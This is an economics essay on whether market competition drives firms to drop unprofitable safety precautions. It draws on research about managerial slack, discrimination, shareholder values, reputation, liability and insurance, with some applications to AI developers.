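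They also often mentioned managerial inertia, which is harder to reconcile with profit maximisation. If a chain would have to spend $20 million a year on analysts to recover the $16 million, it makes more profit by keeping a single price. If it could do the job for $1 million and nobody has got round to it, its managers are saving themselves effort at the owners' expense. The managers' extra effort would count as a cost to the firm only to the extent that the firm had to pay them for it.

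The Indian experiment allows a better test. If each new practice had carried a hidden cost greater than its benefit, the owners should have dropped it once the consultants left. They dropped about half, and among the reasons they gave most often were that managers had left and that directors lacked the time, which is a cost an outsider might overlook. But the firms kept the remaining practices for years and copied many into plants where no consultant had introduced them. For those practices, ignorance is a much better explanation than a hidden cost.

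The reply can also be stretched to explain any behaviour, because a defender of profit maximisation can always suggest another hidden cost, even an owner's personal dislike of a task. But if every reason a manager has counts towards profit, then a bus company that pays for weekly brake checks out of conscience is also maximising profit, and selection has no non-maximising firms to remove. The survival argument therefore needs a definition of profit narrow enough that firms can fail to maximise it.

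### Entrenched firms and entrenched managers

The firms discussed so far missed profits they did not know about or did not get round to collecting. Managers may also know what would earn more and prefer not to do it, if nobody can replace them.

Entrenchment can protect a firm from its rivals, or managers from the firm's owners, and either kind of protection can exist without the other. A bus company with the only licence in town is protected from rivals, but if its owner reads the accounts every week and can sack the manager, the manager has little freedom and the extra profit goes to the owner. Another bus company may face ten rivals and have a manager whom nobody can remove. She can spend the company's money as she likes until it runs out.

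The threat of a hostile takeover limits how entrenched managers can become. When managers run a listed company badly, its shares become cheap, so an outsider can buy control, replace the managers and profit from the improvement. From the mid-1980s, many American states made such takeovers harder by passing business combination laws. Under a typical law, a buyer who acquired a large stake without the board's approval had to wait several years before merging with the company.

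Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used these laws in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003) to study what managers do when they have less to fear. Each state's law covers companies incorporated there, wherever their factories are. Two neighbouring factories in Ohio may belong to companies incorporated in different states, one in Delaware and the other in California. If Delaware passes a law, it protects only the Delaware company, although both factories face the same local economy. Comparing such factories separates the effect of the law from that of local booms and slumps.

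After the anti-takeover laws passed, protected companies paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff. They closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers would often rather avoid difficult decisions and have a quiet life. Many economists had expected unsupervised managers to expand their companies for the sake of it.

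The anti-takeover laws may be a less clean experiment than they look, because a company's real protection also depended on other state laws, court decisions and defences it had already adopted, as Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry (2018) point out in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*. When they took these into account, the conclusions of nine earlier studies of the laws changed substantially. The direction of Bertrand and Mullainathan's result is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

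Even if we accept the result, it is an average over all industries. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller (2010), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, examined the same kind of law but separated industries by concentration, measured with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. Two bus companies of equal size give an index of 0.5 and ten give 0.1, so a lower number usually means more competition.

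In concentrated industries, companies' operating performance dropped significantly after the laws, while wages, overheads and the cost of other inputs went up. Giroud and Mueller found no significant effect on any of these in competitive industries. When newspapers first reported on the laws, share prices fell significantly for companies in concentrated industries and hardly moved for the rest.

This is some of the best evidence for the survival argument. Managers who had just gained protection from their shareholders did not visibly relax if their company still had strong competitors, which suggests that such protection lets managers relax only when competition is also weak. However, the study depends on the laws that Karpoff and Wittry criticised, and such a test could easily miss a small effect, such as a precaution that cost 1 per cent of a company's profit.

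### What protected firms do with their protection

John Hicks had suggested in 1935 why protected firms might relax. "The best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life," he wrote in a survey of the theory of monopoly. He reasoned that once a monopolist is fairly close to maximum profit, getting closer may take considerable effort and add little. In the formula for the milk price, too, the last small corrections to the price bring in almost nothing.

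Harvey Leibenstein went further in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966). Economists had mostly focused on the harm monopolists do by charging too much and selling too little, which they estimated to be small, often well under 1 per cent of national income. Leibenstein argued that protected firms do more damage by letting their costs rise. He called this X-inefficiency, because the ordinary theory of the firm had no name for it. Costs can rise because employment contracts do not spell out how hard people must work, and managers do not look for better methods unless something makes them.

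One of his examples was a pair of oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For many years, output per worker at one was nearly double that at the other. Then the less productive refinery got new management and began to improve rapidly with the same workforce.

George Stigler replied in *The Xistence of X-Efficiency* (1976) that Leibenstein was mislabelling other people's goals as waste. Workers who take longer breaks are getting something they want, even if it does not count as output. This is another form of the hidden-cost reply, and Stigler was right that slack usually benefits somebody. But this does not show that firms maximise profit, because the owners are still paying for breaks that a stricter manager would have cut. If owners can pay for long breaks without going bankrupt, they could have paid for safety instead.

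Such an arrangement can end quickly, as James Schmitz's *What Determines Productivity?* (2005) shows for the iron ore mines around the Great Lakes. American and Canadian mines had supplied the region's steelmakers for nearly a century without foreign competition. In the early 1980s, as the world steel market slumped, Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago for much less than the local price.

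Output per worker in the mines doubled within a few years, after barely changing in the previous decade. Output per unit of materials rose by more than half, and the mines got more out of their machinery too. Schmitz traced most of the improvement to changes in work practices. Under the old rules, many jobs were reserved for one kind of worker, so a machine operator might have to wait for a repair crew to do a simple job. Once the mines relaxed these rules, they needed fewer people and their equipment stood idle less often.

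The mines had therefore survived for years with costs far above the minimum, which counts against any claim that firms always maximise profit. But the episode also supports the view that competition is powerful, through a mechanism that the theory of selection leaves out. Little of the gain required efficient mines to grow slowly at the expense of inefficient ones, which could have taken decades. Managers and unions saw that their mines might close and changed how they worked. If fear of failure can remove slack this fast, it could also remove unprofitable safety measures much sooner than a comparison of growth rates would suggest.

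### Has market power grown?

How much protection firms have today depends partly on their market power. The best-known estimates come from *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), by Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, who used the accounts of listed American companies since 1955. They found that the average markup, the amount by which price exceeds marginal cost, rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in recent years.

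Company accounts do not report marginal cost, so De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger had to infer it. Take an input that a firm can adjust freely, such as fuel, and let *θ* be the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 per cent more of it. A firm that minimises its costs buys the input until the last pound spent on it adds output worth exactly one pound at marginal cost. It follows that

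price / marginal cost = *θ* / (spending on the input ÷ revenue).

Suppose *θ* is 0.85. A firm that spends 70 per cent of its revenue on such inputs charges 1.21 times its marginal cost. If that share falls to 53 per cent while *θ* stays the same, the firm charges about 1.6 times its marginal cost.

Nearly all of the increase occurred among the firms with the highest markups. The median markup did not change, so the typical company had no more room to forgo profit than in 1980. Companies with high markups also gained market share from those with low ones. This can happen because competition has weakened or because customers find it easier to switch to the best firms. In the second case, a company with a high markup has outcompeted strong rivals and may have to keep doing so.

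Economists also dispute whether the rise in markups is real. James Traina argued in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018) that companies now spend more on marketing and management, which De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger had left out of variable costs. When he included this spending, most of the increase disappeared. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger answer that markups rose by more than overheads did, and that average profit rose from 1 per cent of sales to 8 per cent.

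Steve Bond and colleagues raised a more technical problem in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (2021). The formula requires the effect of an input on the *quantity* a firm produces, but accounts mostly report revenue. If researchers use the effect on revenue instead, the formula gives a ratio of 1 for any profit-maximising firm, whatever its actual markup. Such a firm has to lower its price to sell more if it has market power, so its revenue rises proportionally less than quantity, and the difference exactly cancels the markup.

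The method also assumes that firms minimise their costs, which Leibenstein denied. A monopolist that wastes fuel spends a larger share of its revenue on fuel, so the formula understates its markup. These figures may therefore understate market power where firms have used it to avoid the effort of controlling costs.

Profit after all costs is a better guide than the markup to how much a company could spend on safety. A bus company may charge twice the cost of carrying one more passenger and still need the whole difference to pay for its buses. The rise in profit from 1 to 8 per cent of sales, if it is real, means that some large companies could afford to give up a good deal of profit. The estimates provide no evidence of extra slack at most other companies.

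### Where the slack goes

A company that can afford safety may still not spend money on it. The protected companies in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study spent more on wages and avoided closing plants, and the iron ore mines kept more workers than they needed. Other firms pay their owners more. The bus company with the only licence in town might have £200,000 a year to spare and spend it all on head office salaries, while a company with £50,000 to spare spends £10,000 on brake checks because its owners care about pedestrians.

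A manager who wants a quiet life can even make a bus company more dangerous, because she may never retire an ageing bus or confront a senior mechanic who skips the paperwork. But she may also turn down a risky new route that an ambitious manager would have opened, so it is hard to say in advance whether her passengers are better or worse off.

Error can lower safety too. Owners of the Indian plants had been neglecting precautions that were part of a package of 38 practices that would have made them money. One of the practices was keeping the factory floor tidy, which J-PAL notes was partly meant to reduce accidents. More routine maintenance also reduced machine breakdowns.

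Stronger competition would push firms of this kind towards more safety, if they learned what they were missing before they went bankrupt. The same competition would push a well-run bus company to give up its weekly brake checks. Taking away slack can therefore make one firm safer and another more dangerous. Lack of money also has risks of its own, since some studies find more workplace injuries at firms that struggle to raise finance. Predicting what a particular firm will do requires knowing which precautions it neglects, whether they would pay for themselves, and what the people in charge would do with any money left over.

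## Can the values of owners, managers and staff survive competition?

Some people would spend spare money on safety because they care about the people it protects. Economists have studied a similar case since 1957, when Gary Becker asked in *The Economics of Discrimination* whether an employer who pays to avoid hiring women or Black people can stay in business. Concern for pedestrians is a better reason to give up profit than prejudice, but in both cases the owner spends money on something that customers don't pay for. If competition drives out prejudiced employers, it should drive out conscientious ones too.

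### Prejudiced employers

Becker measured prejudice by how much money an employer will give up to act on it. Suppose many employers dislike hiring women, so women earn less than equally productive men. A prejudiced employer hires men and has higher costs. An unprejudiced employer hires women, charges less and grows, and its demand for women pushes up their wages. In 1973 Kenneth Arrow concluded that under perfect competition only the least prejudiced employers survive.

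Becker (1968), in the encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Economic*, conceded that discrimination persists in competitive economies and at times even flourishes. He explained that the outcome depends on how much employers' prejudice varies as well as on its average level. If the group they dislike is small, a few unprejudiced employers can hire all its members, and the other employers' prejudice hardly affects the group's wages. If the group is large, some members have to work for prejudiced employers, who will take them only at a lower wage.

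Becker also thought that prejudice could last indefinitely where competition was weak. Armen Alchian and Reuben Kessel questioned his reasoning in 1962, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) recounts. They argued that a monopolist who turns away the best applicant loses money just as a competitive firm does, so monopoly alone does not explain why a firm would discriminate more. But many monopolies are regulated and may not keep high profits, they said, so managers take the benefits in other forms, such as the colleagues they prefer. By the same logic, a bus company gives up little by spending money on safety if its regulator would otherwise take that money away.

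American banks provided a good test. Until the 1970s only twelve states let banks open branches anywhere in the state, but the others gradually lifted their restrictions over the next 25 years. *The Division of Spoils* (Black and Strahan, 2001) compared bank wages before and after each state deregulated, allowing for national trends in banking and for what happened to other workers in the same state. Men's wages in banking fell by about 12 per cent after deregulation, and women's by only 3 per cent. *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black, 1999) reported that women's share of managerial jobs rose by about 4 percentage points.

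Banks had apparently been sharing the profits of weak competition with their staff, mostly the men, and could no longer afford to once competition increased. But women's wages fell as well, so competition also reduced whatever generosity the banks had shown them. The wage figures don't show whether prejudiced banks closed or stayed in business and changed their behaviour. Men may also have earned more because they bargained harder, not because employers preferred them.

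Other tests had similar results. Black and Elizabeth Brainerd found that rising imports narrowed the pay gap between men and women more in industries that a few firms had dominated than in already competitive ones. Levine, Levkov and Rubinstein found that bank deregulation raised Black workers' relative wages in the wider economy by making it easier for new firms to open and compete for labour.

### How slowly prejudice disappears

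Researchers have to follow individual firms to observe selection. Weber and Zulehner (2009), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, followed 29,935 Austrian firms that opened between 1978 and 2003. They used a low share of women, relative to the industry average, as a sign of prejudice. Firms in the bottom quarter closed about 18 months sooner than firms with a typical share. Above the typical share, employing more women made no difference to survival.

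Eighteen months is a large effect for a single trait, but it removes prejudiced firms slowly. Weber and Zulehner compare it with a median survival time of 6.25 years. If firms closed at steady rates that left half of typical firms after 6.25 years and half of prejudiced firms after 4.75, the closure rates would differ by about 3.5 percentage points a year. Starting from equal numbers, prejudiced firms would take about 60 years to fall to a tenth of the total. The real process is probably slower, because nearly half of the firms were still open when the data ended, so the true median lifespan is longer. Weber and Zulehner expect discrimination to persist even though prejudiced firms fail more often, because new prejudiced employers keep arriving. In the published version, *Competition And Gender Prejudice* (2014), they add that prejudiced firms disappear faster when competition in an industry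 is stronger.

The Austrian data don't include profits, so the evidence linking prejudice to closure is indirect. Weber and Zulehner acknowledge that managers who hire few women may also be bad at other parts of the job.

Prejudiced firms that survived hired more women over time. In Weber and Zulehner's model, employers start out not knowing what their prejudice costs, so the survivors may simply have learned that women were better value than they had thought. A bus company owner who pays for weekly brake checks out of conscience may already know exactly what they cost, and if so, she would find no new reason in her accounts to stop.

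### Owners who want more than money

Milton Friedman wrote in 1970 that executives should run a business according to its owners' desires, which he took to be mainly making money within the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree that executives should follow the owners' desires but dispute that these are mainly to make money. Many shareholders pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken, and it would be odd if they wanted their companies to ignore the environment and animal welfare.

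In their model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one that earns more but harms outsiders. Each shareholder puts a weight *λ* between 0 and 1 on that harm, where 0 means not caring at all and 1 means caring about a pound of harm to others as much as a pound of lost profit. A shareholder votes for the clean action if

*λ* > (profit given up) / (harm avoided).

Weekly brake checks cost the bus company £10,000 of profit and prevent £30,000 of harm to other people, so any shareholder whose weight on that harm, *λ*, is above one third votes for them. The size of the shareholding makes no difference, because someone who owns 1 per cent of the company weighs £100 of lost dividends against a £300 share of the harm.

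Friedman's followers would reply that the company should make as much money as possible and let its shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree about donations. If the bus company gives £10,000 to a hospital, its shareholders could have given the same money instead. But shareholders can't use £10,000 of dividends to undo a crash. Hart and Zingales's own example is Walmart, which sold high-capacity ammunition magazines. A shareholder worried about mass shootings might achieve more by stopping the sales than by donating the profits to a gun control campaign.

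Even if most shareholders would vote for the brake checks, they may not be able to keep them. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in, so an investor who would vote against a harmful action will still pay full price for shares in a company that has already chosen it. Suppose investors value a bus company at ten times its annual profit, so that the careful company is worth £400,000 with weekly brake checks and £500,000 without them. A buyer can offer £450,000, drop the checks and gain £50,000. Each small shareholder may sell, despite preferring the checks, because no single sale decides the outcome. Buying the careless company to introduce weekly checks would lose money, because the buyer would pay £500,000 for a company that would then be worth £400,000.

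An owner with a controlling stake can refuse such an offer. Zingales (2019) gives the example of Ed Stack, who ran the American chain Dick's Sporting Goods and whose family held most of its votes. After a school shooting in 2018, the chain stopped selling assault-style rifles. Stack said, "I don't really care what the financial implication is." He later estimated the lost sales at about $250 million, roughly 3 per cent of a year's revenue, and the chain remained one of the largest sporting goods retailers. Some AI companies have unusual ownership structures meant to protect their founders' aims in a similar way.

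Scattered shareholders also have some power. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, describe a dramatic increase in shareholders pressing companies on environmental and social issues, sometimes for steps that may lower the value of their own shares.

### Managers and staff

Managers can also spend the owners' money on causes that only the managers care about, until the owners stop them. *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) distinguishes this from two other practices that people call corporate responsibility. In the first, a company takes a longer view of its profits, and competition does not threaten this. In the second, it acts for customers, investors or employees who are willing to pay for it, and it can continue for as long as they are.

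Cheng, Hong and Shue (2013), in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, found signs that owners do stop managers from spending company money on good causes. In 2003 the United States cut its tax on dividends, so managers who held shares in their own company kept more of each dollar it paid out, and spending that dollar on good causes cost them more. Companies whose managers owned a moderate stake then cut back on social responsibility, as measured by rating agencies, more than other companies did. The ratings also grew more slowly at companies where proposals to strengthen shareholders' control had narrowly passed than at companies where they had narrowly failed. These ratings cover many things besides safety, but a manager who pays for brake checks against the owners' wishes is in a similar position.

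Good intentions can also fail without any pressure from owners. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in which people could either take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, participants did not know whether taking the $6 would hurt the stranger, but could find out at no cost. Half of them chose not to find out and took the $6. Similarly, a manager who would never knowingly run a bus with faulty brakes may still put off having the brakes inspected. Bénabou and Tirole also say that people prefer good deeds that others can see, noting that solar panels bring a household more prestige than insulation does. A firm that relies on its managers' wish to look good may therefore make impressive safety announcements but neglect maintenance.

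Staff can pay for a value by accepting lower wages. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real company to hire people for data entry and varied its job advertisements at random. Mentioning the company's charitable work attracted about 25 per cent more applicants, roughly the same increase as raising the wage from $11 to $15 an hour. If the careful bus company spends £500,000 a year on wages, and its drivers would accept 2 per cent less to work somewhere with safe buses, their lower wages cover the missing £10,000. The company then loses nothing by being careful, so competition does not force it to drop the checks. This works only if drivers can tell which company is careful, and if enough of them care. Employees can also object publicly, as the AI workers who signed the open letter about oversight did, but unlike accepting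 a lower wage, this does not help to pay for safety.

### When every rival shares the value

A value that lowers profit weakens a firm's position in the market only if some rival does without it. If both bus companies check their brakes weekly, their owners are poorer than they could be, but each company earns £40,000, grows by 4 per cent a year and keeps half of the market.

One newcomer can upset this arrangement. Suppose a third company starts with a twentieth of the buses, skips the extra checks and grows 1 percentage point a year faster than the others. It would need a little over 300 years to reach half the market. If investors were impressed enough to fund growth 50 points faster than its rivals', it would need about seven and a half years. The outcome depends on the values of the least careful firm and how fast that firm can grow, whatever the average owner thinks. Arrow made the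 same argument about prejudice, but about the least prejudiced employer rather than the least scrupulous. A shared value can last much longer where a newcomer needs a licence, a great deal of money or skills that few people have.

The established companies may change long before the newcomer replaces them. Andrei Shleifer described how this happens in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004). His examples were child labour, bribery, manipulated company earnings, very high executive pay and the commercial activities of universities. He thought that competition often explains why such conduct spreads, though people usually blame greed. A factory that employs children can undercut one that employs only adults. Prices then fall, and so do the incomes of the more scrupulous owners. Shleifer treated ethical conduct as something people buy more of when they are richer, so these owners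 buy less of it. For example, a bus company owner who earns £50,000 a year may gladly give up £10,000 to protect pedestrians. If a rival's low fares cut her income to £15,000, she may decide that she can't afford to, though she cares about pedestrians as much as before.

Shleifer was nevertheless hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct and may also raise their ethical standards. But economic growth takes decades to change what a society will tolerate, while a fare war can halve an owner's income within months.

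### Experiments on markets and morals

In Shleifer's account, owners keep their values but can no longer afford to act on them. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested whether taking part in a market changes what people are willing to do, using laboratory mice that were going to be killed because nobody needed them. Some participants chose between €10 and saving a mouse's life, and 46 per cent took the money. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, knowing that a mouse would die if they reached a deal. In this small market, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less, as were 76 per cent in a larger market with several buyers and sellers.

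Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir noticed that people in the market had several rounds in which to trade, while people outside it decided only once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), they reproduced the original gap and then added treatments in which people faced the choice repeatedly without a market. Repetition explained the effect, and they found no evidence that trading itself made people less moral. The result is still a concern for firms, because a manager who decides every month whether to postpone a safety check faces the same temptation repeatedly, with or without competitors.

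The result of a single experiment may also depend heavily on its design. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and Moral Behavior*, invited research teams to propose their own tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally. They received 95 designs, chose 45 at random and ran them online with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by about 0.09 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise Falk and Szech's 46 per cent to about 49 per cent, not 72. Results varied between designs by much more than chance would explain, so a team using a different design could have reached a different conclusion.

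The average result supports the weak claim that competition pushes people towards less care, but the effect is small. The experiments also measure only how competition affects a person's choices over a few minutes. They leave out the falling incomes that Shleifer described and the closure of firms that refuse to adapt.

### Climate pledges

Companies' voluntary promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions provide a test outside the laboratory. The reader who replied to Hermle argued that if competition eliminates everything unprofitable, companies will either abandon these promises or fall behind. The reader expected neither, and gave Apple as an example. In 2020, Apple promised to make its whole business, including its suppliers, carbon-neutral by 2030. The reader thought Apple had a good chance of succeeding and still leading the consumer electronics market.

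Nobody can yet say whether the prediction was right, because the deadline is still years away. In April 2025 Apple reported that it had cut emissions by more than 60 per cent since 2015. Its goal is a 75 per cent cut, with projects that absorb carbon, such as forests, offsetting the rest. The offsetting is open to dispute. In August 2025 a Frankfurt court stopped Apple from advertising a watch as carbon-neutral in Germany, because the leases on most of the land for a tree-planting project in Paraguay ran only until 2029. Apple has not suffered visibly in the market, and by Counterpoint Research's count it sold more smartphones than any other company in 2025.

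Even if Apple fully met its pledge, that would be weak evidence of how firms with less money to spare would behave. Apple made a profit of about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it could afford to act on its values even at great expense. It is also unclear whether the pledge is expensive, since renewable electricity has become cheap and a green reputation may help to sell phones.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) studied a much larger group in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*. Of 1,041 companies with emissions targets due in 2020, about 60 per cent met them and 9 per cent missed them. The other 31 per cent stopped reporting on their targets, so the outcome is unknown. Most of these companies did what they had promised, which is more than we would expect from Hermle's argument. But some targets may have been easy, and the pandemic cut many companies'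 emissions in 2020 without any effort on their part.

The reader had also argued that companies find public promises hard to drop because breaking them would look untrustworthy. Jiang, Kim and Lu found little sign of this. The press reported on only three of the companies that missed their targets, and share prices did not react noticeably. Yet the companies that missed their targets had received better press and higher environmental ratings when they announced them. If this is typical, a company can get much of the benefit of a promise without keeping it, and whether it keeps the promise depends on the cost and on the people in charge.

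In 2020 the oil company BP promised to cut its oil and gas production by 40 per cent within ten years. It reduced the target to 25 per cent in 2023. By early 2025 its shares had done worse than those of its main rivals, and Elliott, an investment firm known for forcing changes at companies, had bought a stake. That February BP abandoned the target and announced more spending on oil and gas. BP was still profitable, so its investors had made it give up the promise long before competition could have put it out of business.

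## When is safety the profitable choice?

BP's investors made the company give up a promise that they thought was costing them money, but they would have insisted on keeping it if they had thought it was profitable. A precaution can pay for itself by letting the firm charge more for a safer product, improving its reputation, lowering damages and insurance premiums, making recruitment easier, or helping it avoid regulation. Nearly all of these benefits depend on someone other than the managers being able to tell how safe the firm is or trace harm back to it.

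### Customers who notice

Passengers will pay more to ride with the careful bus company only if they value good brakes and know which company has them. Sometimes customers know about a safety feature but don't much care. In the 1950s Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option, and only about 2 per cent of buyers took them. Parents care a great deal about safety when they choose baby products, so manufacturers advertise it.

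Competition can increase spending on safety if the customers are businesses that bear the losses from accidents themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can pay for extra training that makes such mistakes rarer and so lowers its average cost of serving a customer.

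Suppose two agencies offer services that are close substitutes (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), and each has costs at half the highest price anyone would pay. If one agency cuts its costs by a tenth through safer training, then by Tsoy's formula its profit rises by 36 per cent, before paying for the training, and its rival's falls by 13 per cent. If both do it, each agency's profit rises by only 21 per cent. Part of the 36 per cent comes from taking the rival's customers, so competing agencies spend more on safety than they would to maximise their joint profit.

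The company that supplies the language model may spend too little on safety training, because it pays for the training before it negotiates fees and the agencies then keep part of the benefit. If training costs $60 million and is worth $100 million to the agencies, a supplier that can recover only $50 million through higher fees will not pay for it. Tsoy's model covers everyday mistakes, not catastrophes, and the agencies in it reduce only the harms that cost them money.

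### The value of a good name

Customers who can't judge quality before they buy can punish a firm afterwards by going elsewhere. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this threat is enough to make firms keep their promises about quality. They assumed that no court enforces those promises, that managers care only about money, and that customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all.

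Let *m* be the firm's yearly margin, meaning its profit beyond what its assets could earn elsewhere, and let *r* be the discount rate. A pound received a year from now is worth 1/(1 + *r*) pounds today, so all the firm's future margins together are worth

*m*/(1 + *r*) + *m*/(1 + *r*)² + … = *m*/*r*.

If the firm secretly cuts quality, it saves an amount *s* once and then loses these future margins. In this simplified version of Klein and Leffler's condition, it therefore keeps its promise as long as

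*m*/*r* ≥ *s*.

Suppose a bus company has a margin of £40,000 a year and a discount rate of 8 per cent. Its future margins are worth £500,000, so it would be foolish to risk them by skipping a £100,000 brake overhaul. If a fare war cuts the annual margin to £5,000, the future margins are worth only £62,500, and skipping the overhaul becomes profitable.

Perfect competition reduces *m* to zero, and then any saving is worth taking. Klein and Leffler conclude that firms charging the perfectly competitive price for high quality will always cheat. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality they can check, so no firm supplies the better product, even if customers would have paid for it. Besides creating slack, market power can therefore give even a selfish manager a reason to be careful.

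Klein and Leffler argue that prices can stay above running costs even when new firms can enter the market. Firms can compete by sinking money into things that would be worthless without their customers, such as advertising a brand name. A newcomer has to make the same investment, so entry can stop before the margin disappears. Owners then earn only an ordinary return on everything they have invested, but they would still lose the value of the sunk investment if customers left. So reputation can give firms a reason to keep their products safe even without much market power in the everyday sense.

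The weaker assumption is that customers find out. If they do so only with probability *p*, the condition becomes

*p* × *m*/*r* ≥ *s*.

If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the bus company's expected loss is only £50,000 rather than £500,000, so it skips the overhaul. On eBay, where buyers can read a seller's reviews, the seller's sales drop significantly after the first bad review. But a bus company can neglect its brakes for years before anything happens. Customers also have to know which firm was responsible. If they can't tell the companies apart, every company loses passengers after a crash, and the careless one bears only part of the loss. Even well-informed passengers may keep using a company that endangers only pedestrians.

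### Harm larger than the firm

Liability protects pedestrians better, because a court can make a firm pay people who never bought anything from it. But a firm can't pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. One of his examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

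Suppose an AI developer can spend $100 million on a measure that reduces the chance of a $50 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Society avoids an expected loss of $500 million, so the measure is worth its cost. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, a developer worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion. The measure saves that developer an expected $200 million, so it buys the measure. A developer worth $5 billion doesn't buy it, because it would save only $50 million.

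If the measure also delays a release and $150 million of sales go to a rival, the total cost to the developer is $250 million, and the larger developer declines the measure too. The cost to society may be little higher than before, since most of the $150 million has moved from one company to another.

The result also depends on the legal rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law required. If courts would require this measure, a developer that takes it owes nothing after an accident, while one that skips it faces the full 2 per cent chance of losing everything.

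| Value of the developer | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $400 million |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |

Under negligence, the $20 billion developer buys the measure despite the delay, and the $5 billion developer just breaks even on it if there is no delay. Shavell likewise finds in general that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. But courts must know what counts as adequate care, which is hard with a new technology. A careful developer also pays nothing for the remaining 1 per cent risk, which amounts to $500 million in expected harm, so it may build a system that society would be better off without.

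Adding other penalties has a limited effect, because owners can lose the value of their company only once. If every customer leaves after an accident and the company is worthless, a court has nothing left to take. For the $5 billion developer, reducing the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth at most $50 million in avoided losses from that accident, if the accident would make the company liable or ruin it with or without the reduction in risk. Benefits that don't depend on an accident, such as higher prices or cheaper recruits, are additional.

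A developer worth over $50 billion would bear the full cost of this accident, but a $5 trillion accident would raise the same problem. A government can require firms in a dangerous trade to own a minimum amount of assets, a remedy that Shavell (2005) analyses. But a high minimum would also shut out careful small developers.

### Insurers, staff and regulators

Insurance could in principle remove the limit. Full cover for the $50 billion accident would cost $1 billion at a fair price, or $500 million if the developer took the safety measure. An insured developer would save $500 million on premiums by spending $100 million on the measure, the same trade-off society faces.

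But the $5 billion developer has little reason to buy the cover. Without insurance it expects to lose $100 million, so the $1 billion premium would mainly protect other people. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for losses that the person with $30,000 would never have to bear. He shows that under strict liability, only firms that dislike risk and have enough assets will buy cover voluntarily.

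A law could make insurance compulsory, but the insurer would still have to observe how careful the firm was. In Shavell's example, an insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but may not be able to tell how well the plant trains its operators. If it can't, insurance weakens the plant's reason to train them.

Staff can see whether a firm neglects safety more easily than customers or insurers can. If they accept lower pay from an employer they approve of, as the hiring experiment suggested, a firm that neglects safety may have to pay more to recruit, even if the public doesn't know about the neglect. The effect is strongest if the people with the scarcest skills care about safety.

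A firm can also be careful to keep regulators away, but it shares that benefit with its rivals. Suppose an accident would lead to rules costing ten equal developers $10 billion in total. A developer that reduces the chance of such an accident by one percentage point saves the industry an expected $100 million, but itself only $10 million. If avoiding regulation is its only motive, it would rather leave a precaution that costs more than $10 million to its rivals. The incentive is stronger for a company that dominates its industry, unless it expects the new rules to hurt its smaller rivals more.

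### Share prices after recalls and crashes

Cars and aircraft are a favourable test of these mechanisms because their buyers care about their own safety and investigators can often establish what went wrong. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, estimated that when a company recalls a defective product, its market value falls by about twelve times what it pays for repairs or replacements. If that is right, investors expect most of the loss to come from other sources, perhaps lost customers or lawsuits.

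Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the result, and later research has not settled how much shareholders lose. Even a large loss deters managers only if they expect it when they design the product, which may be years before the recall and under a different chief executive. The prospect of a large loss could also encourage a company to hide a defect instead of fixing it.

There is some evidence that carmakers learn from recalls. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert followed 27 carmakers between 1995 and 2011 in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*. Larger recalls led to fewer later injuries and recalls, partly through changes in the cars' reliability. Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, since a better year is likely to follow an unusually bad one.

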